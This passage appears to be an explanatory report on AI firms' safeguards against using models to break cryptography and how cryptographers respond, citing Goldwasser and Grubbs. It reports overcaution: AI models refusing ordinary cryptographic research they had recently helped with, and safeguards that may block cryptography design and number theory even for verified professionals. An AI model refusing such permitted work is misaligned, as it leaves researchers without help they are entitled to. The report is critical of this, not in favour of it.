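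Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports careful disclosure but objects to slowing discovery, because mathematical discoveries can't be kept within one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement to defend their research. She also asked the companies and security agencies to coordinate with the cryptographic research community (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*), a request the joint statement did not repeat. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her view is common among academics in her field.

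Academics are already losing access to AI tools. Grubbs (2026) reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that AI models have begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary cryptographic research that the same models would have helped with weeks earlier. On December 8 Anthropic announced safeguards against using its models to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. It admitted that the safeguards might also block the design of new cryptography and some work in number theory.

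Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. But there are few cryptographers, so even that small share could include much of what they want to do. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that universities and startups won't get. Cryptographers can't avoid the safeguards by joining Anthropic's existing program for verified cybersecurity professionals, because the safeguards apply to its members too.
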